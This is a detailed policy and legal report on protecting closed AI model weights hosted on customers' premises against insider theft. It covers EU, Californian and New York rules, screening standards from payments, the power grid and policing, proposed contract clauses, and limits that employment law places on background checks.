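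The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act against model developers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require changes and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also ask a developer to withdraw a model. The Commission still prefers to begin with technical talks, as it explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

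The details are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers who sign must include insiders among the threats they plan for, whether those people act with hostile intent or leak a model by accident. The listed measures include several that would matter on a host's premises:

- background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, might reasonably gain that ability, or can reach the systems that control access;
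- a secure register of every device and location where the weights are stored;
- individual authorisation for each person with access, reviewed at least every six months;
- limits on how many people have the most direct access;
- data centres open only to required personnel, with regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices;
- periodic tests of staff members' integrity.

Applying this list to hosts would fill most of the gaps in the published contracts. For example, inspections for unauthorised devices could reveal the kind of equipment that the TEE.fail researchers attached to a server.

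But the rule on background checks probably covers only the developer's own people. Its stated purpose is to stop insiders who try to gain "work-related access with the Signatory", meaning the developer that signed. Google has a working relationship with the technician it sends to install the connected version, and might have one with an operating partner it hires as a subcontractor, but it has none with a technician employed by a hospital's outsourcing firm. On this reading, two people doing the same job on identical servers could face different checks because different companies hired them.

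The rules can arguably be read more broadly. The register must account for all stored copies in all locations, so it would be incomplete without the copies at 50 hosts. The drafters also asked developers to interpret the rules in light of their purpose, which is to reduce systemic risk, and a stolen copy is just as dangerous whoever employed the thief.

A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it has to justify the change in a report to the Commission's AI Office. Google could argue that encrypted memory and attestation make background checks on the host's administrators unnecessary, but that argument would be weak when applied to anyone who can physically open the server.

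The code also requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved. For an on-premises copy, the developer can usually learn this only from the host. Cohere's published licence doesn't require the host to report a theft, so the developer might never learn of one and the five-day deadline might never start.

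### Are a customer's weights "unreleased"?

The background-check rule applies only to "unreleased" weights, which could be read to mean weights of models that are not yet on the market. The law firm Freshfields lists the Commission's examples of how a model can go on the market, which include copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure. Under that reading, the first on-premises sale would end the duty to run background checks.

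Weights seem to remain unreleased until the developer publishes them. The code supports this interpretation elsewhere, because it requires developers to protect a model until its weights are publicly downloadable or securely deleted. If selling access counted as release, Google could stop checking even its own engineers as soon as each new version of Gemini went on sale. A confidential copy on a bank's server would therefore still count as unreleased, but the rule would cover the bank's administrators only if they counted as the developer's employees or contractors.

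A model is also exempt if it is less capable than at least one model with public weights. This exemption matters a great deal for smaller developers. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Mistral has published the weights of Mistral Medium 3.5. CIO Influence reports that Cohere released Command A+ under the Apache 2.0 licence. Neither company needs to guard those weights, and any closed model weaker than one of these two is also exempt.

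The code does not explain how to compare two models when one is better at programming and the other at biology. The developer's security duty under the code can also end during a licence. A hospital might install a closed model when no open model is as good, but an open model might match it by the second year. The contract would still apply, and the developer would still have commercial reasons to keep the weights secret.

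None of these duties falls on a host that only runs the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines the responsible "provider" as the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Under the Commission's guidelines, a customer that modifies a model can become the provider of the new version, but the suggested threshold is that the modification uses a third of the computing power used for the original training. A hospital fine-tuning a model on its records would use a tiny fraction of that.

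### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU figure, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Google is far above the revenue threshold, while Mistral and Cohere were probably below it in 2025.

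Such a developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The law does not require background checks or any other specific measure. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

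This gives Google's published promises some legal force in California but doesn't broaden them. Google could face a penalty if it promised to screen every host's administrators and then didn't, but its framework doesn't mention hosts, so it has made no such promise.

SB 53 doesn't define "unreleased" either, but it defines "deploy" to include making a model available to somebody else to use, modify or copy. Google could argue that a deployed model has been released and that the rule therefore no longer covers a host's copy. The attorney general could answer that lawmakers would have written "undeployed" if they had meant that.

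The law's reporting rule is also narrow for theft. Stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, so an administrator selling a copy would not by itself trigger a report.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. It will take effect on 1 January 2027 and give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Like SB 53, it relies on a published framework and doesn't require developers to screen a customer's staff.

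The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was more explicit about location, requiring security for models within the developer's control. A developer could easily have argued that an air-gapped copy in a customer's building was outside its control, although Google might have found that harder to argue about a connected server that it can shut down remotely.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Whose staff the insider rules cover | Position in December 2026 |
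|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's security levels | Neither developer nor host | Anyone with access, as advice only | Published in 2024; no legal force |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Google, through its own policy | Personnel with sensitive access; no mention of hosts | Version 3.1, with some legal force through SB 53 |
| Cohere's framework | Cohere, through its own policy | Cohere's staff; customers handle monitoring in private deployments | Published in February 2025 |
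| EU code of practice | Developers that sign, for models with systemic risk | The developer's employees and contractors; hosts' staff only on a broad reading | Voluntary, but the law behind it has been enforceable since August |
| SB 53 | Large developers | Nobody in particular; the developer describes its own practices | In force since January |
| RAISE Act | Large developers | Nobody in particular | Takes effect in January 2027 |

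### Are the models on customers' premises too weak to matter?

Hosts often get smaller or older models than the ones in the developer's own data centre, and a developer could use this to defend the lack of stricter vetting. If such a model can't give serious help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, stealing it would hurt the developer's business but put the public in little danger. Ordinary screening would then be enough, and stricter checks would turn away harmless applicants for little benefit.

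Google and the EU both accept part of this reasoning. If a model reaches none of Google's capability levels, its framework treats the risk as acceptable and recommends no particular security level. The EU code exempts models weaker than an open model. The argument works well for much of what Cohere and Mistral sell, since anyone can download the weights.

Gemini is a harder case because Gemini 3.5 Flash, though part of Google's smaller line, is a recent model, and a new small model can outperform last year's large one. When Google released Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025, it reported that the model beat its former flagship, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on many benchmarks. Google had already found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its alert threshold for cyberattacks, which is set slightly below the critical level, but did not reach the critical level itself.

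If Gemini 3.5 Flash is at least as good at hacking as Gemini 2.5 Pro was, it has also passed that warning line and may be close to the critical level. General benchmarks can't settle this, so the relevant evidence is Google's own safety evaluation of the model, particularly its cyber results. A score far below the critical level would support the developer's argument, but a score just below it would be a poor reason to relax vetting, because a thief can improve the model after stealing it.

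A model that Google releases may have reached one of the critical levels, because Google's framework allows release if safeguards bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. Those safeguards may include monitoring, suspending accounts, verifying users and blocking newly discovered ways around the model's refusals. Google can do all of this in its own cloud, much less of it on an air-gapped system, and none of it with a stolen copy.

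### What can happen to a copy after the theft

An evaluation measures what testers could get a model to do at a particular time. Someone with the weights can keep working on the model for years, training away its refusals, adding specialised data or connecting it to better tools. Google DeepMind acknowledges that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing them.

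The EU code requires a developer to update its risk assessment if further training, new tools or additional computing power materially changes what a model can do. If the model runs in the developer's own data centre, the developer can then add safeguards or withdraw it. If a host's administrator sold a copy six months earlier, the developer can't do either to that copy.

A theft also does less harm the later it happens, because open models improve. If they take nine months to match a new closed model, someone who steals it at release gains a nine-month lead, while someone who steals it eight months later gains only one month. Strict vetting is therefore most valuable when a model is new, provided the developer's estimate of how long open models take to catch up is roughly right and none matches the stolen model sooner.

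Each upgrade restarts this period. A host that installed Gemini in August 2025 could be running Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same platform in late 2026, with many of the same administrators. The developer would have to either revisit its vetting decision at each upgrade or vet from the start for the most capable model it expects to send before the licence ends.

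## Which further safeguards could a developer write into the contract?

A developer could write much stricter personnel rules into its contracts than those Google, Mistral and Cohere now publish. It could adapt them from several industries that already impose such rules on private companies whose staff hold no security clearance but can access card numbers, payment messages, power-grid controls or police records.

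### Payment cards

Companies that handle payment cards must follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024), mainly because contracts require it. The card networks bind the banks they work with, and each bank binds the shops whose card payments it processes.

Under requirement 12.7.1 of version 4.0.1, a company must, as far as local law allows, screen people before hiring them for jobs with access to the systems that hold card data. The company chooses the checks. The standard's suggested checks are employment history, criminal record, credit history, references and public social media. Screening is only recommended for cashiers, who see one card number at a time.

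An assessor checks compliance with the rule by interviewing the responsible human-resources managers, which is a weaker test than reading a sample of files. The rule also applies only at hiring. The council advises companies to consider screening existing staff who move into sensitive jobs, but a shop assistant who becomes a database administrator may never be screened.

The company must keep a list of outside providers, get each one's written acknowledgement that it is responsible for the card data it handles, and review its compliance at least once a year. If a provider fails a requirement it agreed to meet on the company's behalf, the company fails it too. The council advises companies to ask about subcontractors but does not require it.

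### Payments between banks

Swift runs the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. After thieves used it to steal $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, Swift drew up security rules for its customers. Under one of these, control 5.3A, a bank screens the people who operate its Swift systems before appointing them to that role, and periodically afterwards. This description follows the 2022 wording, as copied by Securitm, a compliance-software service.

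This covers promoted employees, whom the card standard can miss, as well as contractors, consultants and the people who administer the virtual machines that run the Swift software.

But the "A" in 5.3A means that the control is advisory, according to Open Security Architecture's *SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework v2024*. Open Security Architecture counted seven advisory controls in 2024, and Elevate Consult counts six for 2026 in *SWIFT CSP Controls*. The one that became mandatory covers back-office data, according to Keyfactor's *SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework*, so 5.3A is probably still advisory. Banks need an independent assessment and must attest every year that they meet the mandatory controls, according to Swift's *Understand controls*. A bank could therefore pass without having screened anyone.

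### The power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) makes them binding in the United States. NERC's *Cyber Security — Personnel & Training* (CIP-004-7) applies to anyone with electronic access or unescorted physical access to the more important control systems.

The utility must confirm the person's identity and check seven years of criminal history, covering where they live now and anywhere else they lived for at least six months. It needs written criteria for judging what it finds, and it must repeat the assessment at least every seven years. For contractors and vendors, the utility must verify that somebody carried out the same checks.

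Every quarter, the utility also verifies that everyone with access has an authorisation on record. It keeps its evidence for three years, and NERC or a regional body enforces the standard. Giving access to one unchecked person is a violation of the lowest severity, and giving access to four or more is a severe violation.

A developer shouldn't copy the seven-year limit, which let the Akhter brothers through at Opexus.

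In *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), FERC approved 11 grid-security standards revised to suit utilities that use virtual machines. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) lists CIP-004 among them. The revisions take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

### Police records

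American police forces often hire private companies to run their computers. The FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024) requires anyone with unescorted access to unencrypted records, including those companies' staff, to pass a fingerprint check against state and national files. In the FBI's example of a local police department, the rule covers the contractor's IT administrators and the cleaners.

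A felony conviction normally rules a person out, though an official can make an exception if the offence was less serious and happened long ago. The agency keeps a list of everyone it has authorised and must produce it on request.

A federal regulation requires the agency to attach a Security Addendum to its contract with the private firm. Each of the firm's employees signs a page acknowledging the rules, and the agency keeps these pages for auditors. The agency must report violations to the FBI, which can cut off access. Neither party can change the addendum without the FBI's consent.

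The FBI's policy also has an exemption that a developer could adapt. If a police agency stores encrypted records in a commercial cloud and only the agency holds the keys, the cloud company's staff need no fingerprint check, because they cannot read the records. By the same logic, a developer could exempt an administrator who only logs in remotely to a server running confidential virtual machines. The exemption could not extend to anyone who can physically open the server, since physical attacks such as TEE.fail can defeat the encryption.

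The FBI released version 6.1 of its CJIS Security Policy in June 2026, and the California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin* (2026) lists no changes to the screening rules. FBI auditors will use version 5.9.5 until 31 March 2027, according to Knox Systems' *The Complete CJIS Compliance Checklist for Agencies and Vendors* (2026).

| Rules | Required check | Who verifies it | Source of the duty |
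|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 12.7.1 | Company's choice, before hiring | Assessor, by interviewing managers | Contract |
| Swift 5.3A | Bank's choice, before appointment and periodically | Nobody has to, while the control is advisory | Swift's terms for its customers |
| NERC CIP-004-7 | Identity and seven years of criminal history, at least every seven years | NERC or a regional body | Regulation |
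| FBI policy and addendum | State and national fingerprint checks | The agency and FBI auditors | Regulation, which also requires a contract clause |

A developer has no regulatory powers, so it most resembles the card networks, which make their rules a condition of doing business. But the networks have far more bargaining power, because a shop that rejects their terms can't take cards, while a bank that rejects Google's terms can run an open model instead.

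The FBI's addendum is the best model for the contract's wording, because every contractor gets the same text and each employee signs it. But a developer can't copy the fingerprint check, because the FBI allows these checks only where a statute authorises them.

### General standards that a clause can cite

A developer can cite an existing screening standard instead of writing its own. Three are widely used, and each leaves some details for the contract to specify.

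Special Publication 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a catalogue of security controls. Under control PS-3, an organisation screens people before giving them access and rescreens them under conditions it sets. Under PS-7, it sets personnel rules for outside providers, monitors whether they comply, and requires them to report when someone with access leaves or changes jobs.

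NIST leaves the deadlines in PS-3 and PS-7 blank, so a clause that only cited those controls would let the host choose its own. The FBI's policy fills in the blanks for both controls and requires providers to report a departure within 24 hours.

Outside auditors certify companies against ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard. The screening control in its 2022 edition calls for background checks before people join and on an ongoing basis, in proportion to the risk and the sensitivity of the information. Many large hosts already hold a certificate, but it may cover only part of the business, so the developer should ask whether it covers the machine room and the people who run it.

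Screening under the British code of practice BS 7858 covers identity, address, right to work, financial history and criminal record, and the employer should account for the applicant's past five years, including gaps between jobs. People can start work after preliminary checks, with the rest normally to be completed within 12 weeks. So a developer that cites BS 7858 in the contract should add that nobody gets access to the model weights until all the checks are complete.

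### Clauses on who gets access

The clauses below are meant for models with closed weights.

The most useful change would be to replace Google's "reasonable number" of Designated Persons with a list of names and set a maximum in the order form. The list would give each person's employer, task, kind of access and date of last check. The host would update it before anyone new started and, as utilities do, compare it every quarter with the accounts and door badges in use.

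A list of the people allowed access prevents theft by people who never needed it and by former staff whose accounts nobody closed. It also helps after a leak, because an investigator can start with ten names and a log. The clause requires a few hours of the host's work each quarter, and a manager can no longer send whoever is free.

The screening clause should name a standard and add what that standard lacks. For administrators, the developer might ask for ten years of criminal history where the law allows, a web search, a short list of relevant offences such as computer crime, and a repeat check every few years. These checks guard against people like the Akhters, whose past contained a clear warning. The host pays a fee for each person and may wait weeks before a new administrator can start. Most insiders would pass such a check, so a developer with limited bargaining power should use more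 of it on the list.

The contract needs a separate identity clause because a record check can't expose a stolen identity. NERC requires utilities to confirm identity but lets them choose the method, and a host with the same freedom might rely on video calls, as KnowBe4 did. The clause should require the host to check each staff member's identity in person and hand over a physical login key at the same meeting. The host then knows that the person it checked received the key, although that person could still lend it to someone else. These meetings are cheap for local staff but expensive if the outsourcing firm's night shift works on another continent.

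All of these duties must also bind the outsourcing firm, the reseller and the hardware vendor. A flow-down clause would forbid the host from giving access to any firm that hadn't accepted the same terms and agreed to impose them on its own subcontractors. Each person on the list would sign a page, as with the FBI's addendum. These measures protect against a night-shift subcontractor whom nobody has checked or told that the weights are secret.

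Extending the contract's terms to subcontractors, known as flow-down, may cost the host more than any check. The host may have to reopen an outsourcing contract with years left, and the supplier can charge for the change. The host could avoid some of this by banning subcontractors from the model's servers. Google's older terms for its connected equipment include a similar ban on third-party administrators.

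### Clauses on how people work

A two-person rule prevents someone from attaching a device to the server or copying a backup while nobody is watching. The extra staff time depends on how much work the rule covers. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,750, so keeping a second person on site day and night takes about five extra employees. If the rule covers only opening the server, changing the key rules and exporting model files, and those tasks take five hours a month, the host needs 60 extra staff hours a year.

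The second person has to know what to look for. A security guard won't recognise an extra circuit board under a memory module, so the developer should supply photographs of the server's normal interior. Ideally, the two people should also work for different employers, which makes it a little harder for friends or relatives to act together, as the Akhters did.

The rule works less well for ordinary containers, because an administrator can read the weights from memory without going near the machine. The host could require a colleague to approve each session that uses full administrator rights, and block large transfers by default. Requiring similar approval for changes to the model's instructions and filters would make tampering harder. Members of many software teams already review each other's changes this way.

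A separate clause should bar the people who control the decryption keys from accessing the hardware, so that a thief would need an accomplice or a physical attack. Key-holders should have no badge for the machine room, and hardware staff should have no account on the key server.

Separating server administration from holding the keys takes at least four people, two for each job so that one can be ill or on holiday. This is easy for a large bank but hard for a hospital with three IT staff. A smaller host could let the developer or an outside company hold the keys, but the server would then need a connection to the key holder. With ordinary containers, there may be no separate key to guard, and the best substitute is to prevent server administrators from editing the logs that record their own work.

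### Clauses for leavers, repairs and old drives

NERC requires utilities to remove a dismissed person's remote access and unescorted physical access within 24 hours. The FBI's policy has the same deadline for disabling system access. A 24-hour deadline is too slow for model weights, which a departing worker could copy in minutes.

The clause should require the host to close all of a person's accounts and deactivate their badge before telling them that they are dismissed. The FBI's policy mentions that organisations do this in certain situations. When someone resigns, the host should remove their access on the day they give notice, since thefts of intellectual property often happen around then. Suppliers would report departures on the same day.

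Shared passwords can defeat all of this. On some systems, NERC gives utilities 30 days to change the shared passwords a leaver knew, so the developer would do better to ban shared accounts. Removing access quickly requires HR and IT managers to coordinate, including in the evening, and the host loses some of the work the leaver would have done during the notice period.

Repairs need supervision because a technician has a good reason to open the server. Two people from the list should check the technician's identity and tools, watch the work, and photograph the interior before and after. The clause should apply from the day the server arrives so it also covers installers. Supervision takes staff time and can delay a repair.

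Drives should not leave the building in readable form. The FBI requires agencies to overwrite digital media at least three times or demagnetise them before disposal, and to destroy broken media. Overwriting and demagnetising suit magnetic disks, but servers for AI models mostly use solid-state drives, which demagnetising doesn't erase and overwriting may not erase completely. The host should shred these drives in front of a witness or, if they only ever held encrypted weights, destroy the key. Hardware vendors usually want failed parts back under warranty, but some sell an option to keep the drives.

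### Example: a bank with 35 people

Suppose a bank runs a closed model in confidential virtual machines, with a key server in the same building. Nine of the bank's administrators manage both the model's servers and the key server. Twenty people from an outsourcing firm share the night and weekend shifts, and they have administrator accounts and badges for the machine room. The hardware vendor may send any of six technicians, who also have badges.

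All 35 have some way to reach the weights. The nine could misuse the keys, and the other 26 could carry out a physical attack if they had the skill.

The bank first moves the model's servers into a locked cabinet, so that a badge for the room is no longer enough to reach them. It then limits each of its nine administrators to the access their work requires. Three become key-holders and give up their badges. Three look after the servers and lose their accounts on the key server. The other three work on other systems and lose both kinds of access.

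The outsourcing firm nominates four people who live near the building. The other 16 still watch for alerts and run the bank's other systems, but they can't log in to the model's servers or open the cabinet. The vendor's six technicians give up their badges and enter only with an escort.

| Group | Access before | Key-holders | Server staff | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 with no access |
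| Outsourcing firm | 20 | 0 | 4 | 16 who see alerts only |
| Hardware vendor | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 who need an escort |
| Total | 35 | 3 | 7 | 25 |

The list now has ten names. The bank screens all ten people, meets each in person and gets their signatures. Assuming an invented risk of 1 in 10,000 per person per year, the chance of a theft at this bank falls from about 0.35% to 0.10% a year. If the developer had 50 such customers, the chance of at least one theft a year would fall from about 16% to 5%. These estimates leave out the small risk from escorted technicians and the benefit of separating the keys from the hardware.

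### A night-time outage at the bank

At 2:10 a.m. the model stops responding. One of the outsourcing firm's 16 unlisted staff sees the alert but can't log in, so he phones the two listed server administrators on call, one from each company.

The outsourcing firm's engineer logs in from home over the bank's private network and restarts the virtual machine. The machine has not changed, so it passes attestation and the key server releases the key automatically. The model is running again, and nobody has had to wake a key-holder. Many outages would end here, and the new rules would have added one phone call to the bank's response.

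If the server itself has failed, the bank has to decide whether the repair can wait. It can wait until morning if the model searches loan files. But if the model checks payments for fraud, the bank should already have a second approved server or an older fraud-detection system to fall back on.

When the repair can't wait, both on-call administrators travel to the building to meet the vendor's technician. They check her identity document against the name the vendor sent, open the cabinet together and watch her work. If she replaces a processor, the key server won't recognise the new one until two key-holders approve it, which they can do from home.

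The contract also needs a rule for repairs when one of the administrators is unavailable. A key-holder could suspend the server's key, and one administrator could then supervise the repair alone. The model would stay off until two listed people had inspected the machine. The bank would lose some hours of service, but a device attached during the repair would have no weights to copy.

Firefighters are an exception. NERC's draft *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-004-7* (2023) concludes that utilities can't require background checks on emergency responders before admitting them in certain emergencies. The bank can treat a fire like the single-administrator repair, with an inspection before the model restarts.

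An insider could stage an outage to get time alone with the server. The bank should therefore report every use of the emergency exception to the developer within a day or so. If a host needs the exception every month, it probably has too few people on its list.

### What the host might object to

Cost is the most likely complaint, and the background checks are a small part of it. At $150 each, another invented figure, checking ten people costs $1,500. Paying one server administrator and one key-holder $100 each per night to be on call costs $73,000 a year. The developer can reduce the bill by accepting checks the host has already done for another purpose. A bank may have screened the same administrators for its card or Swift systems, and a utility may have screened them for its control room.

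Staffing is harder to solve with money. With three key-holders, each is on call every third night, and every second night when one is on holiday. If two of them resign in the same month, the bank can't approve a new processor until it has trained and screened replacements. The bank could keep two reserves who have passed the checks but get access only when needed.

Smaller hosts may not be able to comply at all. For them, the developer could hold the keys or offer a model with open weights, or the host could use the model in the developer's cloud. Relaxing the clauses for small hosts would put the developer's weights at the sites with the fewest security staff.

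Hosts will also object to a developer deciding who may work in their building. A bank's regulator expects the bank to control its own systems, and a hospital can't wait for Google to approve an electrician during a power cut. The developer can meet much of this objection by limiting the clauses to the locked cabinet and the key server. It can also ask to be notified of new names without having the right to approve them. It then couldn't block a person it distrusted, but a developer rarely knows more about an administrator than the employer does.

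### Staff supplied by the developer

A developer could send its own people instead, an option Google already offers for air-gapped systems. The developer would hire, train and screen them, and could dismiss them. Background checks under the EU's code of practice would clearly apply to them.

Staffing one post day and night takes five employees, so a post at each of 50 customers would take 250. That is half the 500 people that 50 banks like the one above would list, but the developer would have to pay all 250, and each would be a potential insider too. Most of the time they would have little to do. A regional team that visited for installations, repairs and disposal would be much smaller, though a bank might wait hours for it during an outage.

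Many hosts would dislike having the developer's staff on site, because they chose to run the model on their own premises partly to keep outsiders away from their data. A bank would reasonably want to screen the developer's staff as strictly as the developer wants to screen the bank's. European customers who want protection from interference by an American company might refuse altogether.

The contract could also have the developer hold the keys and send a technician whenever someone has to open the server, while the host's staff handle the network, the power and ordinary restarts. The bank would then need no key-holders of its own, which would cut its list from ten names to seven. But this arrangement needs a connection to the developer, which an air-gapped host doesn't have, and the bank's staff would still be alone with the locked cabinet at night.

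## What does the law allow a host to check, and what may it tell the developer?

In almost every jurisdiction, a host may check the people who run its servers, but the law limits which records it can see, when it can ask for them and with whom it can share the results. For example, a ten-year criminal-record check is routine in Texas, while a private employer in Munich usually can't get one.

A developer can't avoid these limits by demanding security clearances, since running a commercial model gives the host no grounds to request them.

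The host can't privately copy the whole investigation either, because it has no right to search intelligence files and a 1988 US law bars most private employers from giving applicants lie-detector tests. Some governments do vet private staff who never see classified information. Under the European Union's directive on critical entities, a hospital or power company that its government designates as critical can request official checks on people in sensitive jobs. That part of the directive doesn't cover banks. Because the directive is meant to keep essential services running, a hospital might also struggle to use it for someone who only looks after an AI model.

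### Criminal records in the United States

The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies whenever an employer buys a background report from an outside firm, even if the report contains no credit history. The employer must tell the person in a separate document that it may order a report, and must get their written permission. If the employer wants to reject the person because of the report, it must first send them a copy and a summary of their rights. The Act sets no waiting period, but many employers allow five working days for the person to point out mistakes, such as a conviction that belongs to someone with the same name. If the employer still rejects the person, it must send a second notice that names the screening firm and explains how to dispute the report.

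These steps don't apply to a web search by the host's own staff, which is the kind of check that could have exposed the Akhter brothers at Opexus.

Federal law lets screening firms report convictions of any age. California generally bars them from reporting convictions more than seven years old, so a developer that asked for a ten-year check there would get a report with the same gap that let the Akhters pass screening.

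Discrimination law affects how the host can use the result. A rule against hiring anyone with a criminal record tends to exclude a larger share of Black and Hispanic applicants. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, such a rule can be illegal even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, unless the employer can show that the job requires it. Courts have considered how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but rejected applicants can still sue. A rule limited to computer crime and theft from an employer would be fairly easy to defend, since a server administrator would have the opportunity to repeat those offences.

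More than a dozen states and many cities have "fair-chance" laws, which control when a private employer may ask about a criminal record. In California, employers with five or more staff must make a conditional job offer before they ask. They then have to assess the record individually and give the applicant at least five business days to respond before making a final decision. The law exempts jobs for which another law requires a criminal-record check. A check required only by a contract with Google doesn't qualify, so the host has to follow the full procedure.

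Some places also restrict credit checks. New York City bans most of them but makes exceptions for people who regularly handle trade secrets or can change a company's digital security systems. Someone who could copy closed weights would probably fall under one of these exceptions.

### Germany and its works councils

Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows the use of data about criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. An administrator's consent is therefore not enough on its own. Regulators also doubt that staff can consent freely when their job depends on it.

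German labour courts let an employer ask about convictions that are relevant to the job. For someone who runs an AI server, these would presumably include data theft and fraud but not drunk driving. The legal basis for recording the answer is a general rule on employment data, which lawyers have questioned since a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice.

A private employer can't order a criminal record from the German authorities. The administrator has to apply for a certificate of conduct and decide whether to hand it over. The certificate usually omits a first conviction if the sentence was a small fine or no more than three months in prison. Most other entries disappear from it after three or five years, plus the length of the sentence if the prison term was longer. Sohaib Akhter's two-year sentence from 2015 would have disappeared before Opexus hired him, so a German certificate would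 have missed it, as the American seven-year check did.

Because the certificate can also list offences unrelated to the job, a cautious host would ask a narrow question and request the certificate only for the few people with the most access. The host could look at it, note the date and return it without keeping a copy.

A host can search the web for information about a person but has to tell them about the search. In 2024 a labour court in Düsseldorf ruled on the case of a university that had searched online for an applicant and found reports of a fraud conviction. The court accepted the search but awarded the applicant €1,000 because the university hadn't told him about the search.

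If the staff have elected a works council, it has to approve employee questionnaires and general guidelines for selecting staff. It also has a say over software that can monitor staff, which would include software that keeps detailed access logs. In companies with more than 20 eligible employees, the employer must ask for the council's consent before each hire or transfer, though the council can refuse only on certain grounds. A conciliation board settles disputes over the questionnaire and guidelines, which can take months. A host should therefore talk to its council before signing the screening clause.

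### The British levels of check

In England and Wales, the Disclosure and Barring Service offers checks at several levels.

| Check | What it shows | Who can have it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Unspent convictions, meaning those still recent enough to disclose, and conditional cautions | Anyone, for any job |
| Standard | Also many spent convictions and other cautions | People in jobs that the law lists, such as solicitors |
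| Enhanced | Also relevant information held by local police | People in a narrower group of jobs, mostly with children or vulnerable adults |
| Enhanced with barred lists | Also whether the person is banned from such work | People doing certain work with those groups |

A job running a company's servers normally qualifies only for the basic check. The employer can request it with the person's consent, or the person can apply directly. A two-year prison sentence generally becomes spent four years after it ends, so a basic check in 2023 wouldn't have revealed Sohaib's conviction either.

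The host can't get round this by making an applicant request their own police file and hand it over. Requiring this as a condition of a job has been a criminal offence since 2015. A developer that writes "enhanced check" into a British contract is asking for something the host can't lawfully obtain.

### Can a developer insist on citizens only?

American employers with four or more staff generally may not treat people differently because of citizenship or immigration status when hiring, firing or recruiting. According to the US Department of Justice, the ban protects US citizens and nationals, refugees, people granted asylum and recent permanent residents. Workers on temporary visas don't have this protection, though they can still complain of discrimination based on national origin.

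An employer may limit a job to citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Google has offered to let customers of its air-gapped platform choose operators by citizenship. A federal agency could make that choice through its contract, but a private hospital's licence with Google is not one of these legal grounds. A hospital that asked an operating firm to hire only citizens would therefore expose the firm to a discrimination claim.

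Export law causes much of the confusion about what a host may check. If a company in Texas shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague, the law counts this as an export to the country where the colleague most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. This "deemed export" may need a licence. US citizens, US permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum don't count as foreign persons, so a company can show them the technology without a licence. A host that turned away a permanent resident to comply with export law would be misreading it.

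The export rules contain no hiring requirements and don't direct employers or staffing agencies to limit jobs to citizens, according to U.S. Department of Justice (2024) guidance for job seekers and employers. The department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) reports that department investigators have found employers breaking discrimination law because they misunderstood the export rules.

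General Motors had to change its practices in 2023 after it required permanent residents to show foreign passports. Under the settlement, according to National Law Review, the company must check permission to work separately from export compliance. A host can do the same by checking permission to work at hiring and asking about export status only when it is about to add someone to the list for a controlled model. It should ask everyone, including people it assumes are American.

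European hosts have less freedom to choose staff by nationality. EU law protects citizens of other member states against nationality discrimination, so a Munich company can't reserve an administrator's job for Germans just because an American developer would prefer it. Britain's Equality Act includes nationality in its definition of race.

### Are closed weights export-controlled?

As of December 2026, the United States has no specific export classification for closed weights, so a developer doesn't need a licence just because it is sending a frontier model abroad. The government briefly had such a classification, and in June 2026 it restricted two models without using it.

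The classification came from the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. It exempted published weights, as well as closed models less capable than the best open one. Commerce would by default refuse licences for most countries, because it feared that a single diverted copy could spread anywhere.

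Under the rule for deemed exports, staff needed no licence if their employer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in the United States or one of 18 other listed places, which included Germany but not India. An Indian citizen working in Texas for a German insurer would have been exempt, while an Indian citizen at the next desk employed by an Indian outsourcing firm would have needed a licence to receive the same weights.

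Commerce announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it wouldn't enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect, although many lawyers have described it as rescinded on the day of Commerce's announcement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew it on 19 November. The classification for weights ended at the same time, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

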